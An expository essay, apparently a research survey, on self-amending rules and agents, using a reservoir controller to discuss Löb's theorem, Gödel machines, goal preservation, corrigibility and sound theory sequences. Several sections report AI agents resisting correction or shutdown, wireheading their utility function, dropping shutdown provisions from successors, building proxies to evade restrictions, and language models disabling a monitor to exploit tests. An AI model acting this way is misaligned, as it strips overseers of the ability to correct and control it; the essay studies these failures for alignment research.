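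The header's guarantee covers only the text, so T must separately prove that the text keeps the water within its limit. Suppose the header also requires the range in clause 1 to lie within 2–8 metres and forbids changes to the code that moves the gates. As with the list of ten ranges, the controller can then adopt the charter under the original clause 2 after a single proof in T that no permitted sequence of ranges lets the water pass 9 metres. The engineers could then change anything outside the header and the gate code, for example by adopting amendment A, without any further proof about the water. But the outer limits would be permanent, even if silt or new gates made a different range better.

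Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on changes to its rules, has textual checks of this kind but apparently doesn't require replacements to keep them. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, call a governance system self-amending if some permitted action changes the conditions for later decisions, such as a vote that raises the approval threshold from 67 to 75 percent. Cardano uses scripts to enforce some limits automatically. Before voting begins, one script rejects any withdrawal that would take the year's total above a cap, which was 350 million units of the currency in 2025. Other limits need human judgement, so a constitutional committee decides, for example, whether a software upgrade has had a proper security audit. Voters can also replace the guardrails script. This requires at least 67 percent of the active stake held by elected delegates, 51 percent of the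 stake held by block producers, and the committee's approval. Talmon and Elem mention no requirement that the new script keep the old limits. If there is none, the limits last only as long as voters want to keep them.

A clause's effect may also change while its wording stays the same. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes a case from New Mexico, where the constitution let the legislature propose amendments at any regular session. Another section forbade changing that provision except through a convention. In 1964 the state used the ordinary procedure to amend a different article, limiting what legislators could consider in even-numbered years to a list that did not include constitutional amendments. The Attorney General ruled that this had altered the protected provision, although its wording was the same. His successor agreed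 that legislators could not propose amendments in those years, but argued that the provision had always meant this. The legislature still proposed eight amendments in 1970.

The same manoeuvre works on the reservoir's header. If the header checks signatures against a register of operators elsewhere in the charter, an amendment could assign all three keys to one person. Two signatures would still be necessary, as T proved, but one person could supply both. The engineers could put the register in the header, but then they could not replace an operator who retires.

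### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

The part of the revision process that finds amendments doesn't need such protection. Davis and Myreen describe the general principle, the de Bruijn criterion, that a theorem prover should produce output a simple program can check. The prover can then be a huge, fast and unreliable program running on a cluster, because the checker will reject its mistakes. Milawa's user interface is deliberately unsound. Users can skip proofs and add any axiom while they work, and the verified checkers examine only the finished proof.

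The same separation lets the reservoir engineers change the searcher without a relative endorsement, because the searcher does not affect which evidence the checker would accept. The searcher still affects which amendments are submitted, so a biased one could keep finding permissible amendments that favour one result and never find the alternatives. The separation therefore guarantees only that every adopted amendment passes the test.

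*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this separation to programs that modify their own interpreters. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a modification, but must supply a proof with it. In the main example, a small trusted program checks proofs that a change is a conservative extension, which here means that programs that already worked still give the same results. One change makes the interpreter treat a number at the front of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The checker admits it because (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Since each admitted change preserves what worked before, any series of admitted changes does too.

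Amin also allows changes to the standard that the checker applies. The interpreters form a tower in which each level interprets the one below, and the standard for changes at one level is data at the next level up. A proposer can change that standard only by passing the check at the higher level. If the tower has finitely many levels, no higher check governs changes to the standard at the top, so the engineers must either leave that standard fixed or justify changing it some other way. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

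### The Gödel machine's single test

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has no separate procedure for rewriting its proof searcher. Every rewrite has to pass the same test, which Zhang and colleagues restate. The machine must prove a target theorem of the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the machine's state at a future time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of its environment, and u is the expected total reward from then until the end of the machine's life. The symbol ⊕ means that only the switch bit's value changes in the state. If the bit is 1, control passes at t₁ to a specified rewriting program, the switchprog; otherwise the current software keeps searching. If the machine checks a proof of the theorem before t₁, it sets the bit to 1. The switchprog may then replace even the text of the axioms.

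The form of the target theorem suggests that whether the Löbian obstacle applies depends on the rewrite. The theorem concerns one particular switchprog, and its form does not require the axioms to prove their own soundness. But u covers the machine's whole remaining life. If the new software will keep rewriting itself when it finds proofs, its expected reward depends on rewrites not yet found. To show that those rewrites will help, the machine would have to infer that a rewrite is better from the fact that the axioms prove it better. By Löb's theorem, the axioms do not support that inference in general.

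Suppose a switchprog only installs a faster proof searcher. T may be able to prove that the new searcher finds the same proofs as the old one, but sooner. That would be enough for a relative endorsement. The target theorem, however, requires higher expected reward, and finding rewrites sooner raises the reward only if the rewrites are good. So an amendment like C could be harder for a Gödel machine to approve than for a controller that uses the relative standard.

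A rewrite that removes the proof searcher, as amendment F does for the reservoir, makes one side of the inequality easier to calculate. The machine still needs an upper limit on what the current software would earn if the search continued. It might have one if, for instance, the new program provably earned the maximum reward at every step and the current software provably had some chance of earning less.

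Schmidhuber proved that every switch made in this way is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the theorem assumes that u can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency alone seems too weak, since consistent axioms can include a false claim about the environment, which could yield a proof of a harmful switch. The result holds if the axioms are true, but people prove it from outside the machine, and it does not give the machine a proof of its own soundness.

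### Being able to rewrite everything

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that might seem to rule out protections such as the header. Their completeness theorem covers programs that read their own source code, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and produce a modified successor. Under the theorem, such a program can reach any source code in finitely many steps, with every version before the last still able to modify itself. In the proof, the program steps through all possible strings in order of length until it has stored the target code as data, then outputs that code as its successor in a final step.

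A self-modifying program can replace even the part of itself that does the modifying, which Zhang and colleagues call the kernel. It stores a new kernel as inactive data, redirects execution to it, and then overwrites the old one. They conclude that no safety rule in the source code is a hard invariant, because some sequence of modifications can rewrite it, and that a guarantee without exceptions needs a boundary outside the program.

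However, the theorem can only describe what a program could become with suitably chosen components, while a revision rule determines which changes the program approves. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier chosen to run through every string. But the same paper defines each step as using the evaluator and modifier that the program already contains, so a program whose modifier always returns its own code unchanged will never become anything else. Zhang and colleagues note that a stricter evaluator limits which steps the system takes. A header that rejects every text without the header is such an evaluator, and the induction about two signatures still holds.

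The kernel replacement shows how a proposal could bypass a carelessly designed header. The proposal could keep every character of the header but redirect execution to a new program further down. The old header would accept this text and then never run again. The induction rules this out only by assuming that the hardware always runs the header first, which is the kind of boundary outside the text that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The proof also doesn't protect against memory faults or an engineer who edits the charter without submitting a proposal.

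## By which objective should a change of objective be judged?

Amendment E moves the flood line in clause 2 from 9 to 10 metres, which changes the standard the controller uses to judge amendments. Whether the controller should accept E depends on which flood line it applies to E itself. Results about tiling do not settle the question, because the parent and offspring in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction share one goal and so agree on what counts as success. From here on, Safe₉(a) denotes what has so far been Safe(a), and Safe₁₀(a) denotes the same statement with a 10-metre line.

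### Judged by the old objective

If the controller judges E by the old line, it must refuse it, for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. After E, the controller could adopt a level of 9.5 metres. T can prove this, at least if the amendment also deletes clause 2, because the proof of Safe₁₀ then needs only facts about the gates and the inflow. The controller therefore has a disproof of E's safety, whereas for A it only lacked a proof.

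The refusal may still be a mistake. Suppose the engineers chose 9 metres after surveying the town, and a better survey puts the lowest street at 10.5 metres. If the objective had been to keep the town dry, E could serve it, because the line was only a means to that end. But clause 2 mentions only the line, so the controller cannot take the new survey into account.

Agents that pursue goals without demanding proofs also tend to refuse such changes. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is, from modification. An agent uses its present utility function to rate every action, including replacing that function. After a replacement, its later actions would serve the new function and would usually score worse on the old one. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*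 (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then works against everything it used to want.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent may delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing them takes substantial resources. It may also add a desire for revenge even to its own detriment, and show this to an opponent as a deterrent. The third exception is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The agent best satisfies that function by overwriting it. Omohundro considers such functions obscure and probably not worth building, but a goal of obeying the charter in force also refers to what the agent has stored.

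Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the goal-preservation argument into a theorem. In their model, each action also selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent they call realistic maximises

E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

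Here E is the expected value, hₖ is the history after k steps, u₁ is the original utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent predicts each later action from the policy it will have by then, so it accounts for what its modified self would do. They prove that if the initial policy is optimal by this measure, every policy the agent switches to will also choose optimal actions by u₁. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but not in ways that lower its expected utility under u₁.

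The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a new policy could act badly in situations that never arise. An agent that predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in place sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

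Since every level between 3 and 7 metres also lies between 2 and 8, a realistic agent that values the original range could accept amendment A if nothing worse followed. But it has no reason to accept a corrected objective that scores lower under the old one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specified u₁ wrongly, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designers expect the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it may even modify itself so that it stops learning.

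### Judged by the new objective

The controller would not adopt E if it judged E by the 10-metre line either. After E, it would act on proofs of Safe₁₀, so the argument about amendment A applies again with the new figure, and a consistent T cannot prove Safe₁₀(E). Suppose instead that the dam is 20 metres high and the engineers propose a flood line of 30 metres. T can prove that the water never passes 30 metres under any charter, because it would spill over the dam first. A controller that judged changes by the new objective would therefore refuse E and adopt the 30-metre line. After that, every amendment would pass, including Z, the order to keep the gates shut.

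Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent they call hedonistic, which maximises

E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

The agent now scores each history with the utility function it has just selected. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that selects the function "always 1" gets 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible total, whatever it does in the world. In their example, a chess program discovers that the text interface where it enters moves also accepts a command to replace its utility function. It installs one that always returns 1 and then has no reason to play well.

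A change can still fail by the objective it introduces, as an amendment would if it let the water rise to 11 metres and set the flood line at 10. But whoever drafts an amendment can choose the water level and the flood line together, so the new objective is hardly an independent check.

### Judged by a procedural goal

A third option is to give the agent a permanent goal of satisfying whatever objective is validly in force. The controller would keep the water between 2 and 8 metres while the charter requires that, and between 3 and 7 once A is validly adopted. It could also accept E, because moving the line by the proper procedure does not conflict with following the procedure.

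Ross's unwritten norm, under which people must obey an authority until that authority names a successor, has the same form. Suber objects that wanting to avoid a contradiction is a good reason to make a law, but not a reason to think the law already exists. The engineers can meet this objection by building the procedural goal into the controller. The goal is then a fixed rule above the charter, like Ross's norm, but the engineers know it exists because they put it there.

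The procedural goal shares a drawback with the hedonistic agent. If the controller gets full marks for satisfying any objective in force, it gains when an easy objective replaces a hard one. The word "validly" stops it from installing the easy objective itself, but it could still try to persuade the operators to sign one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the same problem in AI systems that can influence their users' preferences. It compares eight standards for judging a system's conduct when those preferences change, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

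### Is the procedural goal circular?

The objective in force depends on which amendments were valid, and their validity depends on the revision rule in force. That can look circular, since an amendment may change the revision rule. Numbering the steps removes the difficulty. Let C₀ be the original charter and let proposal n be the text and evidence that the engineers submit at step n. Then:

- Cₙ₊₁ is the text of proposal n, if the revision rule in Cₙ accepts the proposal.
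- Cₙ₊₁ is Cₙ otherwise.

To find C₅, one needs C₄ and proposal 4. To find C₄, one needs C₃ and proposal 3, and so on back to C₀, which the engineers wrote. So the definition is well founded, and T can prove by induction that exactly one charter is in force at each step. A rule amendment adopted at step n first affects the decision at step n + 1. Take a simpler charter in which signatures are the only evidence required:

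| Step | Signatures required by the charter in force | Proposal | Signatures on it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Require two signatures | 1 | Adopt |
| 1 | 2 | Narrow the range to 3–7 metres | 1 | Refuse |
| 2 | 2 | Require one signature | 2 | Adopt |
| 3 | 1 | Narrow the range to 3–7 metres | 1 | Adopt |

The controller refuses the narrower range at step 1 and adopts it at step 3 on the same evidence, but it is clear at every step which rule applies.

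The judgment would be circular if the charter in force after a decision had to govern that decision. The proposal at step 0, for example, has one signature. If the controller adopts it, the new rule requires two signatures, so the adoption was invalid. If the controller refuses it, the old rule stays in force, and under that rule the controller should have adopted it. Neither decision is consistent here. If an unsigned proposal contains a clause that makes it valid, both decisions are consistent, so requiring the later charter to govern doesn't determine which is right.

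The definition also requires every check to finish. A rule that accepts a proposal whenever some proof of it exists could leave the controller searching forever, with no next charter. A rule that checks only the submitted list of formulas avoids this, and so does any rule with a time limit after which the controller rejects the proposal.

H. L. A. Hart gave essentially this answer to Ross. In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber adds another objection. If legal change has to be a deduction, the old clause must still authorize the new one after the old clause has been repealed, which the legal philosopher J. M. Finnis called "transtemporal validation". The controller requires only that the old rule accepted the proposal, and repeal does not change that fact. This is closer to what Suber calls the procedural model, under which a change is valid once the required steps have taken place,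 even if the outcome contradicts the rule that produced it. Suber finds this model logically anomalous, but it is an ordinary description of a machine.

### Where Tarski's theorem applies

The controller can identify the charter in force, but it also needs a definition of what it means to satisfy that charter. For a fixed list of ten objectives, the engineers can easily write this definition case by case. But if clause 1 can be any sentence in the language of T, they need a single formula, Sat(x), that holds of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true.

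Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the same language can do this. The diagonal lemma, used earlier to prove Löb's theorem, gives a sentence M that is equivalent to "Sat does not hold of M". If the engineers made M the objective, the controller would satisfy M exactly when it did not satisfy M. T can express that a sentence has a proof, but it has no single formula that expresses truth for all its sentences.

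The engineers could define satisfaction in a richer language. But if a later amendment stated an objective in that language, they would need an even richer one. They could not put "satisfy the objective in force" into clause 1 as one objective among others and give it its full meaning in the original language.

Computable tests avoid the problem. Suppose each objective is a program that reads the log of water levels so far and returns "pass" or "fail" within a million steps, where running out of time counts as a fail. A single arithmetical formula can describe the result of running any such program on any log. The counterpart of M would be a program that simulates itself on the same log and returns the opposite answer. It cannot simulate its full million steps and still have a step left to answer, so it runs out of time and fails, without contradiction.

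The procedural goal then becomes the single sentence "at every step n, the log so far passes the test in Cₙ." Under this restriction, a test can check only that the water has not yet passed 9 metres, not that it never will. Although T can now state the procedural goal, it may not be able to prove that the controller will achieve it. For example, the engineers might adopt an impossible test, such as one that requires the level to be both below 3 metres and above 7. If the revision rule excluded impossible tests by requiring a proof in T that the controller can pass, T would again have to trust proofs that nobody has yet submitted.

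### A correction provision that the agent has no reason to keep

An agent could calculate correctly which charter is in force and still have no reason to build successors that obey it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), using a model with a shutdown button, which they treat as the simplest form of correction. The agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Soares and colleagues want the agent to shut down if the programmers press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They also want it to have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and to build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026) still uses these conditions to define corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction.

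Suppose the agent has a utility function N for normal operation and another, S, that rewards shutting down. If it simply switches from N to S when someone presses the button, it will try to prevent the press when S offers too little and to cause it when S offers too much. Soares and colleagues therefore study a correction term based on a proposal by Stuart Armstrong. For a first action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

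f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

The term f(a) makes the outcomes equally valuable in expectation whether or not the programmers press the shutdown button. If they press it, the agent does shut down, because f(a) depends only on the agent's first action and cannot affect its choice of the second. But f(a) also removes any reason for the agent to make its successors obey the button.

Imagine that the agent is writing software for a new set of gates and can include a shutdown command at a cost of 1 unit of normal utility. Without the command, a press would leave the gates running, which S rates at −1,000. These figures are only an illustration:

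| Software for the new gates | N if no press | S if press | f(a) | S + f(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the command out because f(a) fully compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent always prefers the action with the higher normal utility, however small the gain and however large the loss under S. It will not give up any normal utility to carry the shutdown provision into a successor or its own rewritten code. If including the command did not lower normal utility, the agent might include it, but would have no reason to prefer doing so.

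The correction term doesn't even remove every incentive to cause a press. In another example, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent values both cases at what it expects without a press, so it values the arm at 10. A controller with this utility function might likewise provoke a correction whenever the weather was unfavorable.

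Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to keep successors correctable to a conflict between two of their own conditions. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of N until its shutdown button is pressed cannot also give up any N to keep its successors correctable. The paper leaves open how much N the agent should give up. There should be some limit, since the agent might otherwise use up valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it can still shut down.

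Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a later construction that lets the agent refuse updates to its goal without penalty. It scores each action by the value the agent could expect under its original goal if it refused the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives the score when it chooses the action, and future scores don't count. Blocking an update in a way that sacrifices some of that value therefore scores lower than refusing it, and accepting scores slightly higher. Hudson proves that this makes an agent willing to accept updates for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The theorem does not directly cover the procedural goal, because whether an outcome satisfies that goal depends on the objective in force.

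Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompts warned that a monitor would shut the models down if it detected them planning to do this. The models disabled the monitor in 73 percent of cases on average when they were told simply to pass the tests and that they could disable it. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 percent. The models had no successors to build, so the experiment is evidence about whether they accept correction, but not about whether they would pass the provision on.

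Hudson adds a penalty for creating any successor that is not recursively corrigible, which means any successor that resists updates or has reason to create agents that do. The penalty exceeds the difference between the best and worst scores available, so the agent always scores higher by avoiding it. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties of this kind encourage an agent to look for loopholes in their wording. Hudson's theorem rules this out by assuming a known, complete set of the actions that create penalized successors, but Hudson leaves defining that set to others.

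### Motive and proof

The agent in Soares and colleagues' model does not face a Löbian obstacle. It calculates what the new gates will do after a button press and knows that the damage will be 1,000. A stronger theory would give it no better reason to include the shutdown command. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does not face the obstacle either, because it chooses an exactly optimal policy without needing to prove in T that its successor's proofs are sound. It resists correction because its old utility function gives it a reason to.

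The reservoir controller has the opposite problem. Clause 2 requires it to protect the flood line, and it would adopt amendment A if it had a proof of Safe₉(A). Giving it a stronger preference for safe successors would not produce that proof.

The header from the previous section rejects any new charter that lacks the same header. As long as every change goes through it, the controller needs no motive to preserve it. But a controller that can also write software for other machines could build a second controller without a header. Omohundro gives a similar example, in which designers make a system averse to changing its own code and the system builds proxy agents to do the work instead. An agent that can build a proxy needs a reason not to build one.

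Hudson's penalty could supply that reason, but the agent must still know which successors to penalise. Whether a successor is recursively corrigible depends on the agents it would create, and on the agents those would create. If each of them decides what to build by finding proofs in T, an agent that also reasons in T runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove that the whole line is corrigible. It could instead penalise every successor whose code lacks the header, which it can check by comparing text. That would rule out some harmless designs, and the agent would still have to recognise when an action creates a successor.

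## Can the logic be repaired so that amendments can continue without end?

A controller that starts with T(3) as its standard of proof can make only three amendments that leave further amendment open, because each theory proves the soundness of only the weaker ones below it. To keep amending forever, the controller needs an endless list of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, where U₀ is the original standard of proof, U₁ is the standard after one amendment, and each theory proves the soundness of the next. No theory on the list proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not immediately rule the list out.

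### An endless list without conditions

Let each Uₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Every theory Uₙ on this list is inconsistent. To see why, let Y be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves Y.

1. Each Uₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Each Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, by the axiom for the sentence 0 = 1.
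3. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is what Y states.

Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves Y, then Y". By Löb's theorem it then proves Y, and since its theorems are true, Y is true. Step 2 requires Peano arithmetic to prove the general statement that, for every n, Uₙ vouches for Uₙ₊₁. A repair can work by making that statement unprovable in Peano arithmetic.

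### Herreshoff's condition

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published such a repair in 2013. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Let ψ(n) mean "the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Vₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then: if Vₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

A program can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so if ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, and each Vₙ endorses Vₙ₊₁ unconditionally. But "ψ(n) for every n" means that ZFC is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Step 2 can no longer be taken for all n at once, so the derivation of Y fails.

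The new list might still be inconsistent for some other reason. To exclude this, suppose V₀ proves 0 = 1. The proof must use a false axiom, and since Peano arithmetic's axioms are true, the false one is an axiom of trust. So ψ(0) holds and V₁ proves something false. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) holds and V₂ proves something false, and so on forever. An inconsistent V₀ would therefore imply that ψ never fails, which means that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument. If V₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could also verify the proof of 0 = 1 and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So V₀ is consistent if ZFC is.

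The repair has a drawback. Each Vₙ proves that ψ fails somewhere, although for any particular number it proves that ψ does not fail there. This can be shown by adding the claim "ψ never fails" to every theory on the list. If the enlarged Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ₊₁ alone would prove that ψ fails somewhere. The enlarged Vₙ would have to accept that conclusion, but it contains the opposite claim, so it proves that the enlarged Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. This time Peano arithmetic can prove that this holds for every n, and the argument about Y shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Since adding "ψ never fails" makes each Vₙ inconsistent, each Vₙ must already prove that ψ fails somewhere.

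A controller reasoning in V₀ therefore expects its chain of trusted successors to end at some amendment it cannot identify. If ZFC is consistent, that expectation is false, and it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the engineers want the silt behind the dam flushed, and an amendment tells the controller to do so as soon as a search program finds a contradiction in ZFC. V₀ proves that the program will find one and that the controller will therefore flush the silt, but if ZFC is consistent, the controller never will.

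### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that every such list has this problem. If infinitely many theories extend Peano arithmetic and each proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" greater than every natural number. In such a model of V₀, the code of a contradiction in ZFC can be one of these extra numbers. The proof assumes that the list can be defined in arithmetic, which is true of any list that a program could generate.

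The theorem is named after a paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version in which an agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and the agent never presses the button.

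The agent needs to trust the argument that its next version will find. If agent n reasons in Vₙ, it has that trust and proves that the button will get pressed. Every agent on the list proves this, but the button is never pressed. An agent that reasons in ZFC and builds successors that also use ZFC cannot finish the argument, because it cannot infer that a sentence is true from the fact that ZFC proves it. If it presses the button by default whenever it lacks a proof that waiting is as good, the button gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

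One objection, in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, is that the agent's argument is like an induction without a base case. The argument goes wrong only if the line of successors can continue forever. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button. The objection correctly identifies the error but doesn't solve it for an endless chain of amendments, because such a chain has no last agent.

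The paradox carries over to amendments, though this is an inference from the button example. Suppose a town's charter requires some future convention to decide who pays for moving the lowest street, a decision every convention would rather postpone. The charter sets no deadline and lets a convention adjourn once it has proved that a later one will decide. The tenth convention reasons that the eleventh will either decide or adjourn with a proof that a later one will. If it trusts the eleventh convention's proofs, it can adjourn, and the eleventh can do the same. If this continues, every convention proves that the decision will be made, but none makes it. A deadline solves the problem. If the charter requires a decision by the twentieth convention, that convention cannot adjourn by relying on a later one.

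### Trusting a successor only to be consistent

The flood line differs from the button because it is a prohibition. If the water passes 9 metres, a finite calculation up to that time can show it. If nobody ever presses the button, there is still no time at which one could say that the goal has failed. Logicians call a sentence Π₁ if it states that every number passes a test that a program can always complete. "The water never passes 9 metres" has this form if a program can compute the water level at any time from a model of the dam and the inputs so far.

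Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this to construct an endless list without false beliefs. Wₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and a single axiom:

if ψ(n), then Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Wₙ can prove ψ(n), so it proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent. It can therefore prove that any Π₁ sentence provable in Wₙ₊₁ is true. A Π₁ sentence says that every number passes some computable test, so if it were false, some number would fail. Wₙ₊₁ could prove that failure by computation, so it would prove both the sentence and its negation, which contradicts its consistency.

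Fallenstein shows that the list is consistent by reasoning in ZFC about what would follow if ZFC were inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The axiom of Wₙ then has no effect, so Wₙ proves exactly what Peano arithmetic does. Wₙ₋₁ adds that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Wₙ₋₂ adds that Wₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to W₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent in this case. So if W₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove its own consistency, and would therefore be inconsistent. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the whole list is too. Each theory's only extra axiom is then a true statement about consistency, so all the theories are sound.

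The theories still get slightly weaker, since Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent and Wₙ₊₁ does not. But the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of Peano arithmetic, but had not checked this.

The engineers could use this list for the reservoir, building it from T instead of Peano arithmetic. This should work if ZFC can verify T's axioms within a mathematical model of the dam. Clause 2 would then read: "Replace any clause, this one included, when a proof in Wₙ shows that the replacement never lets the water pass the 9-metre flood line, where n is the number of amendments adopted so far." Amendment A narrows the range, and W₀ proves that the gates keep the water below 9 metres until the next amendment. The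 controller will adopt the next amendment only with a proof in W₁ that it is safe, and W₀ proves that any safety claim with such a proof is true. So W₀ proves that A is safe, and the controller can narrow the range. The controller can then use W₁ to approve another amendment in the same way, and the process never has to stop. Fallenstein does not discuss amended goals, so this too is an inference, but the note's example of a suitable goal, "do not destroy the world", is a prohibition of the same kind.

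Rule amendments such as B and C can also pass if W₀ proves a relative endorsement for them, but the controller must still refuse E. It must also refuse an amendment that stops the count and permanently fixes the standard of proof at W₀. The safety of that rule would imply that W₀ is consistent, which W₀ cannot prove. W₁ cannot approve a return to W₀, because the consistency of W₀ implies the consistency of W₁, which W₁ cannot prove.

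The list only removes the need to prove that all of the successor's mathematics is sound. A false axiom about the river could still make a safety proof worthless.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Such an agent must prove that a new plan earns at least as much as its default plan. This comparison involves infinite sums, but the agent can restate it as a Π₁ sentence: for any times s and t, what the new plan has earned by s, plus the most it could earn after s, is at least what the default plan has earned by t. A computer can check each instance because the rewards still to come have a known maximum. In the button example, discounting makes pressing later worth less than pressing now. Since the theories are sound, the agent cannot prove that waiting forever is just as good.

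The Gödel machine has a further difficulty, because its target theorem requires a strict improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, so it cannot rule out that its present software will derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some other rewrite is good, and happen to adopt the best possible program. The machine therefore cannot prove that the proposed rewrite is better than keeping the present software. The controller avoids this difficulty because clause 2 does not require an improvement.

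### One theory with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method called parametric polymorphism, due to Fallenstein, in which the standard of proof never changes. It adds a constant κ to the language, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. The theory Tκ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement φ(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0, then: if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

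Unlike the earlier axioms of trust, this one is about the theory's own proofs. It is nevertheless true for every value of κ, by induction:

- If κ is 0, the axiom has no effect.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem φ(κ) of Tκ is also true when κ is n, so φ(n) is true. When κ is n + 1, the axiom requires only φ(κ − 1), which is φ(n). So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

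Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove every instance of the soundness schema for sentences that do not mention κ.

For the reservoir, clause 2 would now require a proof in Tκ that the replacement keeps the water below 9 metres for κ days. If amendments are at least a day apart, the controller can approve A by the following argument. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the gates keep the water below 9 metres until the next amendment, b. The controller will adopt b only if Tκ proves it safe for κ days, so the axiom implies that b is safe for κ − 1 days. At least one day has passed since A, so those κ − 1 days cover the rest of the κ days. Hence A is safe for κ days.

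The controller can repeat this argument after every amendment, with clause 2 unchanged. It could even approve N, which restates the present charter and which T could not prove safe, and B then passes too. In general, a rule amendment that keeps the gates safe passes if Tκ proves that everything the new standard accepts is provable in Tκ. A relative endorsement is therefore enough for adopting a new standard of proof, which was not true under the original clause 2. A standard that accepts more than Tκ proves still needs some other justification.

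The engineers can see that the controller's proofs hold for every value of κ, so the water stays below the line for any number of days. The controller cannot reach this conclusion because it cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case its safety proof covers no time at all. Tomorrow it will again prove that the charter is safe for κ days, even though a day has passed. It is hard to say what κ would mean to such a controller, or what believing the axioms of Tκ would involve. The axioms work as a formal device, but nobody would normally accept an assurance that a dam is safe for an unspecified number of days, possibly none.

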